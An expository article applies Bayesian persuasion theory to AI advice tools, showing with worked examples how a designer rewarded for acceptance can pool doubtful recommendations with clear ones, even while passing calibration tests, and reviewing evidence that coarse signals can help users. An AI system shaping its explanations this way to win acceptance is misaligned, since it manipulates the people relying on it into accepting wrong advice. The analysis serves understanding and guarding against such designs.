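# AI explanations designed to win acceptance: pooling doubtful cases with clear ones

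## Background: AI advice, confidence and the prosecutor-and-judge example

Many AI systems advise people instead of acting for them. The system recommends a diagnosis, a loan decision or a code change and gives reasons, and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. Someone has to choose what those reasons look like, including how easily they let the person tell a recommendation that is almost certainly right from one that is only slightly better than a guess.

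Economists call the general version of this choice Bayesian persuasion. They study how far one person can steer another's decision just by choosing what information the other gets, when the other reasons correctly and knows how that information was chosen. For AI advice, the theory implies that a designer who earns more when people accept the advice earns the most by explaining the clear cases and many of the doubtful ones in the same way.

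A tool called AI Consult gives a concrete example of the parties. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, runs it inside the electronic record that clinicians fill in during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model reviews the notes each time the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. In one case, a red flag helped a clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

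Penda's staff designed these explanations by writing the instructions and worked examples that determine which problems count as red. The clinician makes every final decision. Both sides mostly want the same thing, fewer mistakes. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that a later randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients also found better clinical decisions, but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes.

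But Penda also wanted clinicians to act on the advice. They had used an earlier version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback, so Penda worked to raise uptake. Suppose instead that an outside vendor supplies the tool, for a fee that depends on how often clinicians accept its recommendations. The clinician still wants correct decisions, but the vendor wants recommendations to be accepted whether they are right or wrong.

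American rules on medical software assume much the same division of roles, with the maker shaping the explanation and the clinician deciding. Under the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software stays outside medical-device regulation only if it meets four conditions. One is that it lets clinicians review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The agency suggests what to disclose, including missing or corrupted input data, but accepts other approaches that serve the same purpose.

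### Confidence, thresholds and pooling

The designer is the party that chooses how the system explains its recommendations, and the user is the person who accepts or rejects them. The system's confidence, *p*, is its calibrated probability that the recommendation is right in the case at hand. Calibrated means that *p* matches how often recommendations with that confidence are right. For example, the recommendation is right in 80% of the cases with *p* = 0.8.

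The user's acceptance threshold, *t*, is the lowest probability of being right at which she prefers to accept. It depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the example of a physician deciding on a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient is worth 0, and doing no biopsy is worth some amount ε in between. If the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy is worth *p* on average, so the physician should go ahead when *p* is at least ε. Her threshold is ε. More generally, if accepting a right recommendation gains her G compared with rejecting it, and accepting a wrong one loses her L, then

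t = L / (G + L).

A user for whom a wrong acceptance is four times as bad as a right one is good has a threshold of 0.8.

A case is clear if its confidence is above the threshold and borderline if its confidence is somewhat below it. The user would reject a borderline case if she saw the confidence. An explanation policy determines which explanation she gets at each level of confidence. Under full disclosure, she always learns the confidence. Pooling instead gives cases of different confidence the same explanation, so she cannot tell them apart.

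Pooling is common and often isn't meant to deceive. AI Consult's three colours pool cases. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) mentions a dental platform that shows disease risk in three coloured bands instead of raw probabilities, and pretrial risk scores that run from 1 to 6. A rational user who sees a pooled explanation should average over the cases that produce it. If a tool gives the same explanation at confidence 0.9 and at confidence 0.5, and the two kinds of case are equally common, a user who knows this should believe 0.7 whenever she sees it. If her threshold for accepting is 0.7, she accepts both kinds, whereas she would have accepted only the cases at 0.9 if she had seen the numbers.

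### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example of why a sender would want to do this comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the paper that gave the field its name. A prosecutor gets 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent and 0 otherwise, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know at the start that 30% of defendants are guilty.

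The prosecutor can influence the judge only through the investigation. He decides which forensic tests to run, whom to subpoena and what to ask the expert witness, and the law then requires him to report the full outcome. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, describes the order of moves. The sender (here the prosecutor) picks the design, the receiver (the judge) sees that choice, and only then are the facts of the case and the result determined. The judge may well know that the prosecutor chose his tests to get convictions, and she takes that into account.

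If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge has only the 30% chance of guilt to go on, and she acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts all the guilty and no one else, which is 30% of defendants. He can get more convictions than that, even from a judge who cannot be fooled.

He can get 60%. The best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones, chosen at random. For the other 4/7 of the innocent it returns "innocent". Take 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent:

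1. All 30 guilty defendants get the result "guilty".
2. So do 3/7 of the 70 innocent defendants, which makes another 30.
3. The judge therefore sees "guilty" 60 times, and in 30 of those the defendant really is guilty.
4. The remaining 40 defendants get the result "innocent", and all of them are.

Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a cause once the evidence is in, puts the same thing in one line:

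P(guilty | result "guilty") = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough for a conviction. The judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that he then convicts. This assumption matters little, because a prosecutor who did not want to rely on it could group 29 innocent defendants with the 30 guilty ones, instead of 30. The judge's belief in guilt would then be 30/59, slightly above a half, and the prosecutor would still get 59 convictions.

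He cannot go much further in the other direction, though. If the investigation returned "guilty" for half of the innocent, 35 people, the result would be right in only 30 cases out of 65, or 46%. The judge would stop convicting on it, and the conviction rate would drop from 60% to zero. Korom and colleagues describe something similar at Penda, where clinicians may begin to ignore alerts if the bar for raising one is too low. (Part of that is plain fatigue with interruptions, which the courtroom model leaves out.)

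Under the prosecutor's best design, the judge convicts 60 people out of 100, 30 of them correctly, and acquits 40, all correctly, so she is right 70 times in 100. With no investigation, she would have acquitted everyone and also been right 70 times. The evidence changes her verdict in 60 cases without making her more accurate overall, while full disclosure would have made her right every time.

### Beliefs must average to the prior

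Why 60% and not some other number? A judge who reasons correctly imposes one constraint on the prosecutor: her beliefs after the result, averaged over all the results she might see, must equal the belief she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of beliefs that meets this condition Bayes plausible. In the example she ends at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

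Full disclosure passes too, since it leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 1 with probability 0.3 and at 0 with probability 0.7. So does an uninformative investigation, which always leaves it at 0.3. The prosecutor cannot make her more convinced of guilt on average, because any result that raises her belief must be offset by others that lower it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, so every spread of beliefs that averages to the prior results from some investigation. The prosecutor can therefore look for the spread that makes conviction most likely. Say the judge convicts with probability *q*. She convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, so those verdicts contribute at least 0.5 × *q* to the average. The average is 0.3, so *q* can be at most 0.6. He reaches that maximum only if her belief is exactly 0.5 when she convicts and exactly 0 when she acquits.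 Out of 100 defendants, 60 then get the result "guilty", and half of those 60 are innocent. There are 70 innocent defendants in total, so the investigation returns "guilty" for 30 of 70, or 3/7, of them.

The judge would acquit by default, so lowering her belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0 in some cases changes no verdict. It does allow her belief to be higher in the other cases, where she now convicts, so the prosecutor gains overall.

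### From the courtroom to AI advice

Most of the parts carry over directly.

| Courtroom | AI advice |
|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Designer |
| Judge | User |
| The defendant is guilty | The recommendation is right |
| Share of defendants who are guilty (0.3) | Share of recommendations that are right |
| Belief at which the judge convicts (0.5) | Acceptance threshold, *t* |
| Conviction | Acceptance |
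| Design of the investigation | Explanation policy |
| Results "guilty" and "innocent" | A strong explanation and a weak one |

The averaging constraint also applies here. If users know the explanation policy and reason correctly, no policy can raise their average trust in a tool above its accuracy. This limits how often they accept its advice. If a tool is right 60% of the time and users have an acceptance threshold of 0.8, they will accept its advice in at most 0.6/0.8 = 75% of cases.

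The prosecutor example fits AI advice less closely in one respect. The prosecutor chooses what to find out, and nobody knows the truth before the results arrive. The designer of an AI tool usually has the tool's confidence already and chooses how much of it to show. Yang (2025) models this situation in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, where the provider of an algorithm sees a calibrated internal score and then sends advice to a human who makes the final decision.

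Kamenica and Gentzkow treat the two situations as equivalent by redefining the unknown "state of the world" as the most informative result the sender could produce. Choosing a weak investigation is then the same as choosing how much to blur the result of a strong one. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, agree that it makes no difference whether the sender ever sees the truth, so long as his messages can depend on it. Kamenica gives the example of a school that sets a grading policy. The school may know each student's ability before it sets the policy, but in a large school this does not matter as long as employers know how the policy turns ability into grades.

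The redefinition changes what full disclosure means. In court, full disclosure reveals whether the defendant is guilty. An AI system can seldom determine for certain whether its advice is right, so it can reveal at most *p*, and even a fully informed user will sometimes accept bad advice. For the same reason, the 75% above is a maximum that a real tool may not reach, since reaching it would require a set of recommendations that the system could identify with certainty as wrong.

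Graded confidence also makes the designer's job easier, because the designer can sort cases by confidence and set a cutoff. The prosecutor has to choose his 3/7 of innocent defendants at random, because they all look the same to him. Kamenica notes that when the states form a continuum and the receiver has finitely many actions, the sender can do just as well without randomizing.

All of this assumes commitment, meaning that the designer can fix an explanation policy in advance and users know the designer will follow it. In cheap talk, by contrast, the sender can say anything about any case, without proof or penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the original model of cheap talk. A prosecutor limited to cheap talk would call everyone guilty, so the judge would ignore him.

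### Three views of explanation

There are three competing views on whether the courtroom result tells us much about real AI explanations. On the first, the result applies directly. The user reasons well but cannot see the AI's confidence, and the designer wants acceptance and can commit to an explanation policy, so the designer should pool borderline cases with clear ones until the user is only just willing to accept.

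In Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, pooling can help the user. The designer and the user want the same thing, but people handle detailed scores badly. Replacing a score with a few well-chosen categories, which Dreyfuss and Hoong call coarsening, can therefore lead the user to better decisions than the full score would.

Guo and colleagues consider a user who already has the case data and the system's prediction. They call an explanation computed from those two things a garbling, a signal that adds nothing to what its recipient already has. Such an explanation has no value to a rational user, however the designer words it. On this view, if explanations do help real people, it is because people don't get all the information out of the data by themselves.

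## The case that a designer paid for acceptance should pool cases

Suppose a designer earns 1 each time the user accepts a recommendation and nothing when she rejects one. The system's confidence *p* ranges from 0 to 1, and both the designer and the user know how common each level is. The user also knows the explanation policy, so she judges each explanation by the average confidence of the cases that receive it.

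The user gets 1 − *t* from accepting right advice, −*t* from accepting wrong advice and 0 from rejecting. If the average confidence behind an explanation is *m*, accepting is worth

m(1 − t) − (1 − m)t = m − t

to her, so she accepts when *m* is at least *t*.

Researchers have begun to make AI systems the sender in such models. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), the AI is the informed sender, and its aims may differ from the user's. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats choosing which features of a case to point out as a signalling policy. It also credits Rayo and Segal, who wrote at about the same time as Kamenica and Gentzkow, with showing that a sender who can commit generally does best by pooling.

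### Finding the cutoff

A case whose confidence *p* is above the threshold *t* has a surplus of *p* − *t*, and a case below it has a deficit of *t* − *p*. The user accepts an explanation only if the average confidence of the cases given that explanation is at least *t*, which means their total surplus is at least their total deficit. Since this holds for each explanation she accepts, it also holds for all accepted cases together. Conversely, if the designer gives the same explanation to any set of cases whose total surplus is at least their total deficit, the user will accept all of them.

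So the designer has a budget to spend. Clear cases add to the budget and borderline cases use it up, but each accepted case earns the designer the same 1. The designer should therefore include every clear case and then add borderline cases starting with the cheapest. A case 0.1 below the threshold costs a quarter as much as a case 0.4 below it. The designer works downwards from *t* until the surplus runs out, at a cutoff *c* where

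average confidence of all cases with p ≥ c = t.

The designer gives all cases above *c* the same strong explanation, and the user accepts them, while cases below *c* get a visibly weak explanation and she rejects them. If a policy left out cases at 0.6 while including cases at 0.5, the designer could swap them, keep the same number of acceptances and have room to add more.

Economists call this policy censorship, or upper censorship, because it hides differences among the cases at the top. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies it to online platforms that want a driver to take a trip or a shopper to buy. The platform gives every product above some quality the same badge and shows the exact quality of the rest. The shopper then buys some products she would turn down if she knew their quality. Revealing or pooling the cases below the cutoff makes no difference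 here, because a rational user rejects them either way.

If the system reports only a few levels of confidence, the surplus from the clear cases may cover only part of a level. Suppose the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, all equally common, and the threshold is 0.75. The cases at 0.9 have enough surplus to cover all the cases at 0.7 and 40% of those at 0.5. The best policy gives the strong explanation to a random 40% of the cases at 0.5, which brings acceptance to 48%. Without randomizing, the designer would have to leave out that whole level, and acceptance would be 40%.

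### An example with a threshold of 0.7

Suppose every level of confidence from 0 to 1 is equally common for a system, and a user has a threshold of 0.7.

Under full disclosure she accepts the cases above 0.7, which are 30% of the total. Her expected gain on these cases rises from 0 at the threshold to 0.3 at certainty, and averages 0.15. Her average gain over all cases is therefore 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045.

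This 0.045 is also the largest total deficit the designer can add by pooling. Pooling down to *c* adds a share 0.7 − *c* of all cases, with an average deficit of half that, so the total deficit is (0.7 − *c*)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.045 gives 0.7 − *c* = 0.3, so the cutoff is 0.4. The average confidence between 0.4 and 1 is indeed 0.7, and the user now accepts 60% of cases.

| Per 100 cases | Full disclosure | Cutoff at 0.4 |
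|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 30 | 60 |
| Accepted and right | 25.5 | 42 |
| Accepted and wrong | 4.5 | 18 |
| User's total gain | 4.5 | 0 |

Pooling doubles acceptances and quadruples wrong acceptances. Half of the accepted cases have confidence between 0.4 and 0.7, and the user would reject all of them if she saw their confidence. Her losses on these cases exactly cancel her gains on the clear ones. She knows that the strong explanation is right 70% of the time, which is just enough for her to accept.

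*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* asks how much the user benefits when the sender chooses the policy that is best for itself. In this example, she does no better than if she rejected everything unread. She therefore has no reason to open the tool, which gives the designer a practical reason to pool fewer doubtful cases. If the effort of reading the explanations cancels out 0.02 of her benefit per case, the designer has to leave her at least that much. The cutoff then rises to about 0.48 and acceptance falls to about 52%, which is still far above 30%.

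How much the designer pools depends on the user's threshold, *t*. When all levels of confidence are equally common and *t* is at least 0.5, the cutoff is 2*t* − 1 and the user accepts a share 2(1 − *t*) of cases, twice as many as under full disclosure. For a very cautious user with a threshold of 0.9, the cutoff is 0.8 and the user accepts 20% of cases instead of 10%.

At a threshold of 0.5 the cutoff reaches zero. Average confidence is 0.5, so the user would accept every recommendation without an explanation. The designer gains nothing by giving one, because any useful information could only make the user reject some cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender gains nothing from persuasion if there is no information he would want to share. If the user's threshold is 0.45, the designer gets 100% acceptance by staying silent and only 55% by disclosing fully. The user still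 gains 0.05 per case under silence, but would gain about 0.15 under full disclosure. A designer paid for acceptance therefore explains least when the tool is already accurate enough for people to accept its recommendations without an explanation.

### Concave closure

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best policy with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the user's belief, and the vertical axis shows what the designer earns at each one. For a user with threshold *t*, the graph stays at 0 up to *t* and then jumps to 1.

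A policy splits the user's starting belief into several possible beliefs that average to it, and the designer earns the average of the payoffs at those beliefs. With two possible beliefs, this average lies on the straight line joining their points on the payoff graph. The most the designer can earn is therefore the height, at the starting belief, of the concave closure, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. It has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph.

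For a system that always knows whether it is right, the string runs straight from 0 up to the corner at *t* and then stays flat at 1. If the system is right in a share *a* of cases, and *a* is below *t*, the string's height there is *a*/*t*, which gives 0.3/0.5 = 60% for the prosecutor. The sender gains from persuasion wherever the string is above the graph. Disclosing nothing is best if the graph is concave, and disclosing everything is best if it is convex.

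When confidence is graded, Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that drawing the same picture with average confidence on the horizontal axis makes the closure only an upper bound on the share of cases the user accepts. In the example the bound is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, but the designer can reach only 60%, because almost none of this system's cases have confidence near zero. The 40% of cases that the user rejects have an average confidence of 0.2, and the designer cannot use that confidence to bring other cases up to the threshold.

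In *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) give a different proof that the cutoff is optimal, using a convex curve that lies on or above the designer's payoff. In the example, this curve is 0 up to an average confidence of 0.4, then rises in a straight line, reaching 1 at 0.7 and 2 at certainty. We can think of the curve as the payoff of an imaginary third party.

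1. At every average confidence, the third party earns at least as much as the designer.
2. The curve never bends downwards, so the third party gains from spreading the user's beliefs as far apart as possible. Full disclosure is best for it.
3. Under full disclosure, the third party earns nothing on cases below 0.4 and an average of 1 on the 60% of cases above it. That makes 0.6.
4. So no policy can earn the designer more than 0.6, and the cutoff at 0.4 earns exactly that.

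The proof covers every possible policy, including those with hundreds of different explanations or with random ones.

### Indifferent when accepting, right when rejecting

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that one feature of the example holds much more widely. When the user accepts, she is exactly indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If she strictly preferred to accept, the average confidence behind the strong explanation would be above her threshold, and the designer could add more borderline cases.

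She is right to reject the cases she rejects. If she would want to accept one of them, the designer could move it to the strong explanation and raise both the number of acceptances and their average confidence. In the example, every rejected case has a confidence below 0.4. About 8 of the 40 recommendations she rejects per 100 would have turned out right, but she would have rejected those even if she had seen their confidence.

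The user therefore errs only by accepting cases she should reject. An auditor who looked only for good advice that users had rejected would find nothing wrong with the tool.

Exact indifference also makes the policy fragile, because it counts on a user who always accepts at the slightest advantage. Feng and colleagues replace her with one who makes errors. She is more likely to accept the better the advice looks, but never certain to, and when she is indifferent she accepts only half the time. (This is the logit model of choice, in which the probability of acceptance follows an S-shaped curve.)

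Suppose a user with a threshold of 0.7 accepts 88% of the time when average confidence is 0.1 above the threshold, and 12% of the time when it is 0.1 below. With the cutoff at 0.4, she sees the strong explanation in 60% of cases and accepts half of them, so overall acceptance is about 30%, no higher than under full disclosure. The cutoff that maximizes acceptance is about 0.54. The strong explanation is then right 77% of the time, overall acceptance rises to about 37%, and she gains about 0.025 per case, compared with zero at the 0.4 cutoff.

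Feng and colleagues prove that a cutoff policy remains optimal when users are error-prone, and that the designer should pool no more for these users than for rational ones. A designer who ignores the errors may get as little as half of the attainable acceptance. One who doesn't know how error-prone the users are can still choose a single cutoff that secures at least 89.96% of it. So a designer still has reason to pool cases, but a sensible one would stop well short of the point where the user is indifferent.

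A designer may also pool less if they care strongly enough about the user's results. Kolotilin and colleagues let the sender put weight *w* on the receiver's own payoff. In the example, accepting a case with confidence *p* is then worth 1 + *w*(*p* − 0.7) to the designer. At a confidence of 0.4, this is positive for any *w* below 10/3, so the designer still wants every available acceptance and the cutoff doesn't move. With a weight of 10, the cutoff rises to 0.6.

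### Why two messages are enough

If two explanations both lead the user to accept, the designer can merge them. Each has an average confidence of at least *t*, so the merged explanation does too, and she still accepts. The designer can also merge explanations that lead her to reject, which leaves one explanation for each action. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in general that whatever a sender can achieve with any set of messages, he can also achieve by recommending an action that the receiver is willing to follow.

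If the user is rational, then, the designer does best with an explanation that gives her no more information than the word "accept" would. It can discuss the patient's history or the structure of the code at length, as long as none of this helps her tell a case at 0.9 from a case at 0.5.

The designer can pool cases while using different explanations. In the example, the designer could write one explanation for cases at 0.5 and 0.9, another for cases at 0.6 and 0.8, and likewise for every other pair of levels equally far from 0.7. The cases sharing each explanation would then have an average confidence of 0.7. The user would see many different reasons, each apparently fitted to the case, and acceptance would still be 60%.

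Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025), in *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, work out exactly when messages reduce to recommendations. For a single type of user, the condition is that if she would take an action at two different beliefs, she would also take it at every belief in between. A user with one acceptance threshold meets this condition, but a clinician choosing between deciding alone and calling a colleague may not. Suppose she decides alone when the advice is almost surely right or almost surely wrong, and calls when she is unsure. If the designer merged the two messages that let her decide alone, she would be unsure and would call.

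Requiring the tool to state a calibrated confidence would not prevent pooling. In the example, the designer can print "70%" on every case above 0.4 and "20%" on every case below it. Both figures are correct, since 70% of the first group and 20% of the second are right. The tool would pass a calibration test and still get 60% acceptance.

Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study a designer who must keep predictions calibrated to within some permitted error, while users take the predictions at face value. If no error is permitted, the problem is ordinary Bayesian persuasion. If the stated confidence may be off by one percentage point on average over all cases, the designer in the example can lower the cutoff further, to about 0.37, and get 63% acceptance. Feng and Tang find that when the designer's payoff depends only on the prediction, the best predictor for the designer can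 be overconfident only at the high end and underconfident only at the low end, and any predictions in between are exactly calibrated.

### Users with different thresholds

A vendor usually sells the same tool to many users, some more cautious than others. If the designer cannot tell them apart, the designer's payoff from an explanation with average confidence *m* is the share of users whose threshold is *m* or lower.

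Kolotilin and colleagues show that a single cutoff is still the best policy for every possible distribution of confidence if and only if the users' thresholds have a single peak, meaning that thresholds become more common up to some level and less common after it. They reason that raising the cutoff loses the designer acceptances on the cases that drop out of the pool, but also raises the pool's average confidence, which wins over some more cautious users.

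Pooling doesn't always increase acceptance. If thresholds become steadily more common all the way up to 1, the designer gets the most acceptance from full disclosure. If they become steadily less common, the designer gets the most by disclosing nothing. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of users who accept equals the average confidence they see. Acceptance then equals the tool's average confidence under any policy, so the designer has no reason to prefer one explanation to another.

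Thresholds that cluster in two places violate the single-peak condition. Suppose half the users have a threshold of 0.6 and half have 0.8, and all confidence levels are equally common, as before. Under full disclosure, everyone accepts the cases above 0.8 and half the users accept those between 0.6 and 0.8, so the acceptance rate is 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3, or 30%.

If the designer groups only neighbouring levels of confidence, the highest possible acceptance rate is 40%. Pooling everything above 0.6 achieves this, because the average confidence is then 0.8 and all users accept those 40% of cases. Pooling everything above 0.2 does too, because the average is then 0.6 and half the users accept 80% of cases. The designer is indifferent between the two policies, but only the first benefits any users, giving the less cautious half a gain of 0.08 per case.

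The designer can do better by mixing levels that are not next to each other. Start with all the cases above 0.4 and split them into two equal groups, 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 1. Their averages are 0.55 and 0.85. The upper group has more confidence than it needs to win over the cautious users, and the lower group doesn't have enough for the others. So swap the cases between 0.70 and 0.75 with those between 0.40 and 0.45. The averages become exactly 0.60 and 0.80:

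- Cases from 0.75 to 1 and from 0.40 to 0.45 get a strong explanation, and everyone accepts them.
- Cases from 0.45 to 0.75 get a moderate explanation, and only the less cautious half of users accept them.
- Cases below 0.40 get a weak explanation, and nobody accepts them.

Acceptance is 0.3 + 0.3/2 = 45%. No policy can beat this, by the same kind of proof as before. The proof uses a convex curve that is 0 up to 0.4 and then rises in a straight line through 0.5 at 0.6 and 1 at 0.8. This curve is never below the designer's payoff, and it averages 0.45 under full disclosure.

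*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with the same structure. A buyer will take a product if its expected quality is at least 1/2, and will add an extra if it is at least 3/4. The seller earns 0.5 from the product alone and 1 from the more expensive bundle. The seller does best by recommending the product alone for qualities from 5/16 to 11/16, and the bundle for qualities above 11/16 and for the narrow range from 1/4 to 5/16.

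When users differ, a message can no longer be a single recommended action, so Murra-Anton and colleagues replace it with a plan that specifies what each type of user should do. The strong explanation amounts to "everyone should accept", and the moderate one to "accept if you are not too cautious".

The table compares three groups of users who all have an average threshold of 0.7. Full disclosure gets 30% acceptance from each of them.

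| Thresholds | Acceptance, best interval policy | Acceptance, best policy | User gain per case, full disclosure | User gain per case, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.7 | 60% | 60% | 0.045 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.8 | 40% | 40% | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| Half at 0.6, half at 0.8 | 40% | 45% | 0.050 | 0.030 |

Users are better protected when some are more cautious than others. To win over the cautious users, the designer has to make the strong explanation more reliable than the others require, and the others benefit from the extra reliability. Kolotilin and colleagues note that when the sender (here, the designer) can't observe how much reliability each person requires, giving different people different information doesn't help the sender.

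But a designer who could learn each person's threshold, perhaps from her past decisions, would do much better. They could set a separate cutoff for each user, 0.2 for users with a threshold of 0.6 and 0.6 for users with a threshold of 0.8. Acceptance would be 80% in the first group and 40% in the second, or 60% on average, and neither group would gain anything from the tool.

### The cost of keeping to simple intervals

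A policy that gives a case at 0.42 a stronger explanation than a case at 0.74 would be hard to defend in public. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Information Design*, give the example of a school whose students' marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A good company hires students whose expected mark is at least 80, and a lesser one hires those whose expected mark is at least 40. The school gets 1 for each student hired by the good company and 0.9 for each hired by the other. Its best grading scheme gives an A to students above 77.5 and also to those below 2.5, and a B to everyone else. Chen and colleagues don't expect any school to use this scheme, even though the school gets 0.925 per student with it, compared with 0.9 for revealing nothing.

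If the designer's payoff depends only on the average belief, a designer can get at least half of the best possible payoff using only interval policies, which divide the scale into consecutive ranges and give each range its own message. No higher guarantee holds in general. But when the payoff is S-shaped, as it is when the distribution of thresholds has a single peak, the designer loses nothing by using only interval policies.

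If all levels are equally common, the guarantee rises to two thirds. Chen and colleagues could prove this for payoffs of every shape only by allowing the interval policy up to 1.5 times as many messages as the policy it is compared with. Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026) showed in *No Extra Signals Needed* that when both policies have the same number of messages, the guarantee is exactly two thirds for three or more messages and exactly one half for two.

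With two messages, an interval policy can earn at least half as much as the best unrestricted policy. For either message in the unrestricted policy, some interval that starts at 0 or ends at 1 has the same average confidence and contains at least as many cases. An interval policy can therefore match the earnings of whichever message earns more, which is at least half of the total.

In the example behind the two-thirds limit, the designer earns 1 if the average belief is exactly 1/3 or exactly 2/3, and nothing otherwise. An unrestricted policy can always produce one of these averages, by pooling everything from 1/12 to 7/12 in one message and everything else in another. A policy restricted to intervals can do so only two thirds of the time. A designer paid for acceptance, by contrast, never earns less when average confidence goes up, so this worst case can't arise. With thresholds of 0.6 and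 0.8, intervals keep 40 of the 45 percentage points, or eight ninths.

Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *On Monotone Persuasion*, consider why a designer might have to use intervals anyway. A bank regulator, for instance, may be unable to run a stress test that credibly gives weaker banks higher scores. They find the best interval policy when the sender's payoff has two humps, and apply it to a government that censors the press in a polarized society. A government limited to intervals does best by either banning every outlet or permitting a single moderate one. For an AI tool, the corresponding policies are to give every case the same explanation or to use two explanations, one on each side of a cutoff.

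## The case that hiding differences can help the user

A user who sees only whether the AI's confidence is above a cutoff knows less than one who sees the exact confidence. Withholding the exact confidence cannot help a rational user, because she can always ignore detail she has no use for, but it can help a user who would misread it. Dreyfuss and Hoong base their case for pooling on a user who misreads it.

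The designer shares the user's goal and announces the explanation policy in advance, so problems can come only from how she interprets what she sees. She may give the AI's score too much or too little weight, or forget how common bad loans are to begin with. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume little about how she forms her beliefs, except that a higher score never makes her less optimistic.

### Correcting a user who misreads scores

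The designer should show the user the score if she makes no mistakes. If she does, then over some ranges of scores she chooses differently from a rational person with the same information. Dreyfuss and Hoong call these ranges disagreement regions.

The user in the earlier example has a threshold of 0.7 and a tool for which every level of confidence is equally common. Suppose she now discounts what the tool reports, so that her belief moves only 60% as far from 0.5 as it should. A score of 0.8 leaves her at 0.68, below her threshold, so she rejects the advice. She accepts only when the score is at least 0.83. Her disagreement region therefore runs from 0.7 to 0.83, where she turns down advice she should take.

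Now the designer replaces the score with a strong explanation for every case above 0.7 and a weak one for the rest. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that the user's belief after a pooled message is an average of the beliefs she would have had at each score in the pool. The scores from 0.7 to 1 average 0.85. She discounts this to 0.71, which is just high enough for her to accept every case she should. Her gain rises from 0.036 per case to 0.045, the most a rational user could get.

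The calculation is the same as for the designer who is rewarded when users accept advice, except that here the advice the user would otherwise reject is also good.

Pooling can't always fully correct her if she trusts the tool too little. If her belief moves only half as far as it should, the average of 0.85 feels like 0.675 and she rejects everything. The designer then has to raise the cutoff to 0.8 and give up the cases between 0.7 and 0.8. Her gain is 0.040, well above the 0.025 she would get from the raw score. Too much trust is easier to correct. Suppose she would accept any score from 0.65 upwards. If she learns only that a score is below 0.7, she averages over all scores from 0 to 0.7 and rejects. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that when the user would reject without the tool, a single cutoff fully corrects too much trust in it and at least partly corrects too little.

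That result assumes that the designer knows what the user thinks of the case apart from the score, which usually isn't true. A loan officer has read the application and formed her own view, and the same message has to serve officers with different views. Dreyfuss and Hoong propose putting the cutoff close to the "AI-only boundary", the point at which someone who had only the AI's score would be just willing to approve. In the example, that boundary is 0.7.

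The reasoning is that moving the cutoff changes both who follows the message and what the followers do in the cases that cross from one side to the other. It affects who follows because a "yes" means more when the cutoff is high and a "no" means more when it is low. But people are unlikely to react differently to cutoffs of 0.50 and 0.52, so a small move hardly changes who follows and mainly affects the followers' decisions. If the followers' own views of the cases are typical, they do best when they approve exactly the cases that the score alone would justify. This approximation gets worse if the followers are an unusual group or if many people change their behaviour around the cutoff.

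### A test with loan specialists

Lending already uses coarse signals. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention the underwriting software of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from American lenders. The software sorts applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer".

They tested their theory on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a lender whose records show which loans its customers repaid on time. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. One condition had no AI. Another showed the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment as a number. The other three showed only whether that number was above or below a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%.

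Approving a good loan and denying a bad one each earned a $0.10 bonus. Both kinds of error therefore cost the same, which put the AI-only boundary at 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted in their preregistration that this cutoff would do best.

| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| AI score as a number | 70% |
| Cutoff at 30% | 69% |
| Cutoff at 50% | 74% |
| Cutoff at 70% | 67% |
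| *For comparison: approving everyone* | 66% |
| *For comparison: always following the AI* | 82% |

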